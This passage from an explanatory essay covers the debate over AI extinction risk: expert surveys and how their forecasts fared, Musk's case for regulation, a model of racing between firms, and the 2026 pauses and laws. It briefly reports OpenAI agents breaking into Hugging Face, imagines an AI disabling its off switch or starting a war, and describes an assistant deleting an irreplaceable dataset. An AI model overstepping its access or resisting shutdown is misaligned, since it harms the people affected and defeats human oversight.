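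|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics researchers | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of the article | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh concluded that the public expected too much too soon and that society had more time to prepare than people feared. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given answers similar to those of Walsh's non-experts.

Grace and her colleagues were reassured that Walsh's date of 2061 matched their own. But Walsh defined HLMI as a machine that equals a typical worker in most professions, and they defined it as one that beats every worker at everything, so his date should have been earlier. Researchers gave the same answer for both definitions, although they gave very different answers for tasks and occupations. They probably had a rough date for "human-level AI" in mind and did not read the definitions very closely.

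None of these surveys found a consensus, and neither did the first such poll, which Müller and Bostrom describe. In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near AI about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

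### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

Etzioni had tried to correct Müller and Bostrom before Walsh did. In March 2016 the AAAI, the field's main scientific society, sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and important work. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Eighty fellows replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Walsh names Brooks and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, among those who took part.

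In September 2016, *MIT Technology Review* published Etzioni's results under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Etzioni reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", but he did think superintelligent AI was a threat. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, and had inferred from the answers that experts did not see it as a threat. By the same reasoning, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They said the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence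 inevitable. They added that the argument in Bostrom's book does not depend on superintelligence arriving early, and that Bostrom thought the experts in his own poll had put too little probability on late arrival dates.

They were right that the poll cannot support its headline, but their own counter-evidence was weak. They wrote that more than half of the most cited researchers in Bostrom's poll saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That group had 29 people, and a bad outcome can fall far short of catastrophe.

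Dafoe and Russell also recalled Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The episode shows that even the best expert can be wrong about what is possible in their own field, but it is not evidence that AI researchers were wrong, because experts have also dismissed many things that never happened.

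Etzioni's published response was short and friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that claims about risk should rest on data. He did not explain how a question about dates could supply data about risk. Dafoe had worked on the survey by Grace and colleagues, which had asked about both dates and risk a few months earlier.

### Whether the worried were outsiders

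Brooks told an interviewer in July 2017 that Hawking and others who called AI an existential threat all worked outside the field. He said people in the field knew how hard it was to make anything work well enough to sell.

Hawking and Bostrom were not AI researchers. Neither was Musk, though he had paid for AI research and employed people who did it. Tegmark was a partial exception, since he had begun to publish on neural networks. But some of the people who worried did work in AI. Russell had co-written the textbook that many AI researchers had learned from. Dafoe and Russell name Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky among those who had pointed to the risk, and Minsky had co-founded the laboratory at MIT that Brooks later ran.

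The Asilomar conference is also hard to reconcile with Brooks's description, since Hassabis and others who built AI systems discussed superintelligence there. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers eventually signed the conference's principles, as did Musk and Hawking. The principles cover many subjects, so signing them is weak evidence that a researcher feared advanced AI. But the signatures show that many people in the field did not regard the discussion as a concern only of outsiders.

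The survey provides better evidence because it did not depend on famous names. Its respondents were all published machine-learning researchers, and 70% of those asked took Russell's problem seriously. Brooks could instead have made the narrower claim that most researchers did not think the problem urgent, which the 63% figure supports.

Physicists had special knowledge about only some of the premises. Hawking and Tegmark had relevant expertise on whether the laws of physics allow a machine to match the brain, which is partly a question about physics. Their training didn't help them predict how soon engineers would build such a machine or whether companies would be careful, so on those points they were well-informed members of the public. Hawking seems to have accepted this, at least in 2014, when he wrote about AI with Russell.

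Brooks's argument is weak because it assumes that working in AI makes someone good at predicting it. Building robots teaches a person what fails today, but not necessarily what will work later. The 2016 survey paper raises the same doubt about expert forecasts, citing a long study in which political experts predicted political events worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. It suggests that AI may be easier to predict because progress in many technologies is fairly regular over long periods, and because averaging many guesses usually beats a single one. Surveys of researchers may also include too many who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes.

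### Money and motives

Other people discounted the speakers because of what they stood to gain. Facebook used AI to choose what its users saw and to sell advertising, so its chief executive had an obvious reason to dislike rules on AI. Musk had interests on both sides. OpenAI, which he co-chaired, competed with Facebook and Google for researchers, and talk of danger made its mission attractive. In 2017 he also announced Neuralink, a company that would connect brains to computers, and presented it as a protection against AI. But Tesla sold cars that partly steered themselves, and a regulator with new powers over AI might well have started with them.

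A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim, but not a reason to think it false. People can follow Russell's argument about objectives without considering his financial interests. But Musk was asking the governors to take his word when he told them about the advanced AI he had seen, so they had every reason to ask what he might gain.

AI researchers and the people who surveyed them both had interests of their own. The researchers' salaries and grants depended on public confidence in the field. Three of the 2016 paper's five authors worked at Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the paper thanks Bostrom for inspiring it, and the Future of Life Institute helped to pay for it. Grace replies that such surveys are easy to fund, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. The paper's contents are a stronger defence, since people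 trying to manufacture alarm would be unlikely to publish the 63% figure.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Respondents also predicted when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, with each question going to a few dozen of them at most. Enough time has passed to check several of these predictions.

| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 |
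| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | Early 2026 | Chatbots could do it by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | A company reported this in late 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals, unaided | About 2060 | Possibly under way in 2026 |

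AI could write essays about three years earlier than forecast. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US History exam, which includes essay questions. By then, many teachers were complaining about homework written by chatbots.

The Putnam is a yearly contest for university students in North America, with a maximum score of 120 points. Respondents expected AI to take 33.8 years to match its best entrants. Nine and a half years later, in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90. The exact score deserves some caution because the company tested its own model on problems that had been public for a year. Even so, the forecast was about 24 years too long.

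The last milestone is harder to judge because it requires a machine to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and to do so "routinely" and "autonomously". On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs. The release prompted *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). OpenAI warned that results not checked this way could contain errors, and journals have not yet had time to referee the manuscripts. If the work holds up, the respondents' forecast was off by more than thirty years.

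Researchers' forecasts were about right on poker, too optimistic about laundry, and far too pessimistic about mathematics. Brooks's predictions were similarly uneven, good on robots and weak on software. Being an expert in machine learning in 2016 evidently did little to help someone predict when its biggest successes would come. This weakens every argument based on what experts expected, including Etzioni's, as well as the 5% estimate, which is a guess about something much less familiar than a mathematics contest.

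### How later surveys moved

Zhang and colleagues repeated the survey in 2019, and Grace and her group at AI Impacts repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

| Year of answers | Respondents analysed | 50% chance of HLMI by | Median chance of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

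The rows are not strictly comparable. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2022 round kept almost all the 2016 questions, but the 2019 survey reworded many. The 2016 and 2019 figures concern an "extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI, while the 2023 and 2024 figures come from a broader question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

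The forecast dates hardly moved for six years. In 2019 Zhang and her colleagues went back to the people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them. The group's forecast had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though in so small a sample this could have happened by chance. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast moved twelve years earlier. The release of ChatGPT between those two surveys is the natural explanation, but the 2023 survey also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, so the change does not come only from people revising their opinions.

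The latest survey round closed in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, half that of 2016. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and the automation of all occupations a 50% chance by 2098. The puzzling gap between the two forecasts remained, though it had narrowed from 77 years in 2016 to 56.

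The median risk rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean on the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift can double the median when the middle of the group lies between those who answered 5% and those who answered 10%. The spread of answers is more informative. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. But most respondents did agree in putting the risk well above the one in ten thousand at which Zuckerberg's argument works.

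In 2017 the readers in Walsh's survey gave 2039 and his AI researchers gave 2061. The new date puts AI researchers within three years of those readers. Müller and Bostrom's 2040, which Walsh and Etzioni had blamed on enthusiasts, now also looks ordinary. This does not prove that the non-experts were right, because HLMI has not arrived and the two questions define it differently, but the researchers of 2017 had little ground for telling the public that its expectations were too high.

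### People who changed their minds

Hinton, who had answered Etzioni's poll in 2016, is the most prominent researcher to have changed his mind. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun. He also came to expect human-level machines much sooner than before, and turned to work on safety.

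Both signed the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell, Altman and Gates also signed, as did Hassabis, who had earlier called both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme.

The statement's language was much stronger than that of the 2015 open letter, which came from a similar group and mentioned only "pitfalls". However, the statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could sincerely sign it. It also doesn't specify what anyone should do. LeCun did not sign and continued to call the fear of extinction misplaced.

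By September 2026, some of the gloomiest forecasts came from people who had built the systems. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned, warning that both companies were gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, agreed with his concern and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. It also reports an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano, who had earlier warned that the surveys might exaggerate how many researchers worry, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

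Critics can no longer dismiss everyone who worries about AI as an outsider to the field. They have begun instead to suspect the insiders' motives, because talk of enormous power also advertises the product. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on a series of filmed interviews with current and former laboratory staff, in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind herself encourages this suspicion because the company pays her. The organisation behind the series admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety researchers are over-represented. Resignations are hard to explain as advertising. But a dozen volunteers are too few to represent the thousands who work at these companies, and the big surveys probably include too few of those people as well, because they find participants through conferences where the laboratories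 now publish less.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from laboratories and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory researchers. Laboratory staff see the newest systems first and have more to gain from believing in them. Either could explain the difference, and the interviews cannot separate the two explanations.

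Researchers who agree about the size of the risk may still disagree about what to do. In the December 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

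## What to do: regulation, research, restraint or merging with machines

The people who argued in public in 2017 disagreed about the remedy at least as much as AI researchers do now. Musk asked for a regulator, and competing proposals ranged from three modest rules to connecting human brains to computers.

### Musk's argument to the governors

The warning that made headlines on 15 July 2017 came with an argument for regulation. In the transcript, The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*, it goes roughly like this:

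1. Regulation normally follows harm. Bad things happen, the public protests, and after years of opposition from the industry a government sets up an agency.
2. Society could afford that delay with cars, aircraft, drugs and food. With AI, acting after the harm would be too late.
3. Companies cannot slow down alone. If one holds back, its competitors "will crush you", and its shareholders will ask why it isn't going faster.
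4. A regulator therefore has to make all of them pause until it is convinced that they can safely go on.

Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration, Musk's favourite example, in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. But governments sometimes act earlier. American law provided for the licensing of civilian nuclear reactors in 1954, before the country had a commercial nuclear power station. By then everyone knew from Hiroshima how destructive nuclear energy could be, whereas the governors had only Musk's word that AI was dangerous.

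The case for acting early depends mostly on the claim that waiting for problems to appear would leave too little time to fix them. That is true if machines improve very quickly or if a capable one can stop people from correcting it. If people can correct a faulty AI system as they would a faulty aircraft, they can wait, learn from failures and write better rules.

Musk himself had given the governors a reason to wait. Earlier in the session he called regulations "immortal", because nobody goes back to remove them, and recalled old rules that made someone walk a hundred paces ahead of a car with a lantern. A rule written before legislators understand a technology seems especially likely to stay in force after it stops making sense. Musk's remedy was to review the rules regularly. Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, thought the difficulty of changing established arrangements was also a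 reason to hurry. He told NPR, in KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), that once an industry has grown up, regulating it means taking something away from somebody who already has it.

### The race between companies

A simple game makes the claim about companies precise. Two firms each choose to be careful or to go fast. Each cell shows Firm A's payoff first and Firm B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for the basic result.

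| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both go fast and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

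A regulator can change the outcome by fining firms that go fast. With a fine of f, being careful is better whatever the other firm does if 4 − f is less than 3 and 1 − f is less than 0, which is true for any f above 1. Both firms will then be careful and get 3, so both should welcome the fine, which neither will have to pay. This explains how the head of several technology companies could ask for a regulator even though he said he was against over-regulation.

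The fine works only if the regulator can tell who is going fast. If it catches one offender in five, the fine has to be more than 5 to have the same effect. A regulator that knows nothing about what companies are doing could not deter anyone with a reasonable penalty.

Firms might also manage without a regulator if they play the game repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other goes fast, after which both go fast forever, and each values next year's profit at a fraction d of this year's. Staying careful earns 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. Going fast first earns 4 once and 1 every year after that, which is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Staying careful is at least as good when d is one-third or more, which is an easy condition for an ordinary business to meet. The arrangement fails if firms cannot observe each other, or if they think the first to build a superintelligence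 will win permanently, since there would be no next round in which to punish anyone.

The game leaves out the disaster that Musk was worried about. If going fast has a chance x of destroying everyone, and that outcome counts as −100, a firm that goes fast against a careful rival expects 4(1 − x) − 100x, which is more than 3 only if x is below about 1%. Firms that took Musk's warning seriously would not start the race. But a single optimistic firm could start it, and the others would then be exposed to the danger whatever they did. If joining in adds nothing to the risk, even a firm that fears disaster does better by going fast. Musk co-founded OpenAI because he was worried about AI. In March 2023 he incorporated another AI company, xAI, and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

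### The race between states

On 1 September 2017, Russian president Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in a televised lesson for the start of the school year that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". More than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch, according to Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017).

*Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) gives the context for Putin's line, which sounded like a threat. He also said that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable", and that if Russia, which was not leading at the time, became the leader, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology.

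Three days later Musk replied with his tweet that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He named China and Russia and expected every country with strong computer science to follow. In another tweet, which Gajanan quotes, he said that an AI might start the war itself if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the "most probable path to victory".

If Musk was right about this, his case for a regulator is weaker. American regulators can fine an American company but not the Chinese army. Suppose that Firm A faces a fine of 2 and Firm B, in another country, faces none. A will be careful and B will go fast, so the result changes from 1 each to 0 for A and 4 for B. National regulation has slowed one firm without stopping the race. Higgins reported in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* that Musk told the governors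 he doubted companies would leave the United States to escape regulation, but that doesn't address rivals that were never based there.

States can still agree to restrain one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their nuclear missiles. Each could count the other's missile silos from space. Software is much harder to count, but the data centres that train the largest models are big and expensive and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors can look for them.

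### What a regulator would have regulated

The governors listened to Musk in silence, and Hickenlooper said he had spent more time thinking about this speech than about anything else at the meeting. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was less impressed. He had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, and he was surprised to hear Musk ask for new ones "before we know what we are dealing with". He also wondered what policymakers could do beyond pushing for a slowdown.

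Musk answered that the government should first find out what was going on. "Right now the government doesn't even have insight," he said. Rules would come afterwards. He predicted that most AI companies, though not his own, would "squawk" that the rules were bad for innovation.

Brooks asked for something more definite. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reported that on the Monday after the speech he told an audience at MIT that he would rather talk about regulating the self-driving system in Musk's Teslas. Robotics executives from Toyota and Amazon agreed with him, and Amazon's Tye Brady said that people "will always be in charge of our technology", which was the point in dispute. In a TechCrunch interview, quoted at length in the blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), Brooks asked, "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change,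 Elon?" He argued that there is no reason to have a regulation that changes nothing, and that if a regulation does change something, its supporters should be able to say what.

It was a good question, and Musk had no detailed answer. He had told regulators to make companies pause but had not said which companies, which systems or what evidence of safety would let them start again. A rule against building superintelligence would not have affected anyone's work in 2017. But the demand for insight avoids Brooks's dilemma, because requiring companies to tell the government about the most capable systems and their failures would have changed what companies did, even if it forbade nothing.

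Musk moved towards this narrower demand in August, on a call with Tesla's investors. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) quotes his remarks in full. He said that insight "is different from oversight" and that governments should understand AI before deciding on rules. He denied that he wanted to stop its development and complained of "straw man, hyperbole things". The complaint was only partly fair, because although he had already told Ducey that insight came first, he had also told the governors that regulators should order the companies to pause. He still supported regulation six years later, when he told Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, that it would be annoying but "having a referee is a good thing" (Fortune, 2023).

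### Etzioni's three rules

Etzioni thought that Musk confused science with science fiction, but he did not conclude that governments should do nothing. In an article for *The New York Times* at the beginning of September, reprinted as The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he proposed three rules:

- An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator, and "My A.I. did it" is no excuse.
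- It must disclose that it is not human.
- It may not keep or disclose confidential information without the explicit approval of the person it came from.

Etzioni also wanted an "impregnable" off switch and no AI weapons. He argued that governments should regulate applications such as cars and toys but leave research alone, because the field moves fast and nobody can say where it begins and ends. He opposed slowing research down because he thought China would overtake the United States. In a lecture a month later, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (Etzioni, 2017), he also cited Putin's remark and China's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

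These rules pass Brooks's test, since each would change what somebody does. In 2018 California made a version of the second one law for bots that try to sell things or influence votes, and the EU's AI Act contains a broader version. The third is more difficult in practice. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, objected to it in a letter that the newspaper did not print, which he posted as *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2017). He pointed out that AI would have to know all about people, and about those they deal with, to be useful to them.

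None of the rules fully addresses Musk's concern. Making operators liable discourages carelessness, but courts can apply the law only after the damage is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. The off switch comes closer, though Etzioni did not say how to protect it from a machine with a reason to disable it. He illustrated the difficulty in his own lecture, where he imagined asking an assistant to free some space on his hard drive and having it delete a dataset that took years to assemble and had no backup. A law against this would not have restored the data. Etzioni blamed a lack of common sense, while Russell would have blamed a badly specified objective.

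*Eyes on AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, responds to an earlier article by Etzioni and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. It accepts that fear of extinction does not justify regulating all AI development, but holds that somebody should still monitor discoveries as they happen. By August, Musk was asking for something similar.

### The Asilomar Principles

The 23 principles from the January conference were an attempt at restraint without a regulator. Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they were developed. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports on how society should manage AI, condensed them into a draft, sent it to attendees before the conference, and revised it heavily after they replied. At the conference, small groups reviewed the draft, added new principles and wrote competing versions of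 several existing ones. The organisers then surveyed the participants on every version and kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported.

This procedure favours wording that hardly anyone minds. The last five principles, headed "Longer-term Issues", cover the subject of Musk's and Zuckerberg's quarrel. In Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), they amount to the following:

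- **19, Capability Caution:** since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
- **20, Importance:** advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources".
- **21, Risks:** people must plan for and reduce the risks of AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, in proportion to their expected impact.
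- **22, Recursive Self-Improvement:** systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth need strict safety and control measures.
- **23, Common Good:** superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity, not one state or organisation.

LeCun and Musk both attended the conference, and either could accept this list without changing his views, largely because principle 21 refers to "expected" impact. Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. With 7.5 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 750 million lives, while a one-in-a-million chance means 7,500. Two people with these estimates could agree on the principle and still differ by a factor of 100,000 over how much effort it requires. Principle 22 is similarly conditional, because a person who thinks that nobody will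 build such a system would not have to do anything to comply.

Two signatories who commented on principle 19 read it differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the wording but thought it hinted that superhuman AI was coming very soon, which bothered him. He was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists who might use AI to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for the worst, as cryptographers do.

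More than 1,500 people had signed the Asilomar AI Principles by 31 January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). A California resolution proposed in June 2023, reproduced in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), gave the number of signatories as 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others.

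The principles have no means of enforcement. Under principle 5, teams should cooperate to "avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", which in the race game means that both firms should be careful. Even if both firms sign sincerely, each still gets 4 instead of 3 by breaking the agreement, and the document gives neither a way to check on the other.

### Safety research, weapons and best practice

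Musk gave $10 million for research in 2015, betting that technical work could make AI safer without anyone having to stop developing it. Such work could also reduce the pressure to race. If better methods made it so easy to be careful that a firm going fast alone got a payoff of only 2.5 instead of 4, two careful firms would have no reason to speed up. But a firm facing a fast rival would still get 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful, so each firm would need some assurance that the other would be careful.

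Sceptics such as Ng thought the research premature. A more awkward objection, which few people raised in 2017, is that safety research can intensify competition. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method for teaching a program from human comparisons, and companies later used its descendants to turn language models into popular chatbots. The work made the models better behaved but also far more profitable, which brought more money and competitors into the race.

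On 20 August Musk signed an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. The press release, Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), counted 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries. Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed, as did Marcus, the critic of deep learning, since people can fear weapons that pick their own targets without believing in superintelligence. In Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the signatories warned of a "third revolution in warfare" and regretted that the first meeting of the UN's expert group, due the next day, would not take place because a few states had not paid their contributions. The press release called for a ban, but as Fortune (2017) noted, the letter was more cautious, asking governments to "find a way to protect us all".

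Etzioni gave the usual objection in his October lecture. He feared powerful AI weapons more in the hands of terrorists and rogue nations than in the hands of the American military, and he saw some benefit in healthy competition. This is hard to reconcile with his article from the previous month, in which he wrote that nobody should weaponise AI. His better point was that the danger comes from a weapon's autonomy rather than its intelligence, since a more intelligent weapon under human control might kill fewer civilians by mistake. A treaty could apply this distinction by requiring a human decision before each attack. In late September 2026, however, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating one.

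Hawking's proposal in November was the mildest. The Irish Times' *AI might be best and worst thing to happen to humanity* quotes him asking for "the best possible practice and management". Hardly anyone could disagree, but it was unclear what the best practice was. Airlines and hospitals developed theirs largely by learning from accidents, which would be impossible after the kind of accident Hawking feared.

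### Merging with the machines

Musk had another plan in case people could not keep machines subordinate. GeekWire reported that on the day in January when he publicised the Asilomar Principles, he also tweeted in favour of connecting AI to the human brain, which the principles don't mention. His company Neuralink became public in March. He argued that people are already part machine because they rely on phones and computers, but that the connection is very slow. A person typing with two thumbs produces perhaps ten bits a second, while computers exchange billions. He thought a fast enough link would let people keep up with AI instead of becoming irrelevant.

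Kurzweil expected a similar merger but was more cheerful about it, because he saw it as where progress had always been leading, while Musk saw it as a defence. Kurzweil forecast that in the 2030s tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect the neocortex to computers, and that people would become more intelligent by adding artificial layers to it. He expected no contest between humans and machines, because the machines would be part of us.

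A faster connection doesn't speed up the brain. If a task takes an hour of thought and ten minutes of typing, perfect typing cuts 70 minutes to 60. A machine that does the thinking in a second is still 3,600 times faster at that part. Bostrom had similarly argued in *Superintelligence* that the eyes already deliver information faster than the brain can make sense of it, so implants would not remove the bottleneck. Kurzweil's extra neocortex is meant to do some of the thinking itself, which avoids this objection but raises another. If the artificial part does nearly all the work, its goals matter more than those of the biological part, so the alignment problem applies to it too.

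Timing is another problem for the plan to merge with machines. Neuralink first put an implant in a person in January 2024. People with paralysis have used it to move a cursor and play games by thought. This helps them greatly, but it gives them roughly the control other people have with a mouse. Brain surgery for billions of people would take decades, while a company can release a better AI model worldwide in an afternoon.

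### The argument returns in 2026

By 2026, real companies were racing to develop advanced AI. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some risky training for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models, and it shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

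Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) quotes Musk's full response, "Dario is right". Musk had been saying something similar for nine years, but he now had his own AI company, and his response did not commit it to any of the proposals.

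Zuckerberg disagreed again, but more mildly than in 2017, when he had called the alarm irresponsible. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had held back one of its own models. He offered that decision as evidence that firms can be careful without outside oversight.

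On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He had rejected binding guardrails earlier in the month.

The EU, California and New York have passed binding laws. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws mostly provide what Musk called insight, which is also the best available answer to Brooks's question about what behaviour to change. The EU has postponed its requirements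 for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Musk's claim that regulation follows harm has proved only partly correct. The EU and California passed their laws before any AI disaster, so legislators can act early. Washington came closer to the pattern he described, as an agreement followed a summer of incidents, but it did not create the regulatory agency he said eventually follows.

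Events have not supported the claim that responding after an incident would be too late. People contained the Hugging Face attack after it had happened, and OpenAI changed its practices. Engineers normally learn this way, as LeCun had expected. However, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were probably responsible, and a more capable system might do a great deal in that time.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each slowed down alone, so the claim that companies cannot do so was too strong. But these were pauses of weeks or delays to a single model, and Anthropic had already set limits on when it would pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its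 competitors. Firm A reasons the same way when it faces a fast rival. Companies seem able to manage short pauses, but none has yet tried a long one.

Musk was wrong to expect AI companies to object to regulation, or at least wrong about which ones would. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. In the race game, a firm might support such rules if they also bind its rivals. Large companies can also bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so the request may not have been selfless.

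No government has tested his conclusion that a regulator must slow every company at once. The EU can order a model off the European market but has no power over training in Texas or Hangzhou. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks, with the next exchange due by November, but neither agreed to slow down.
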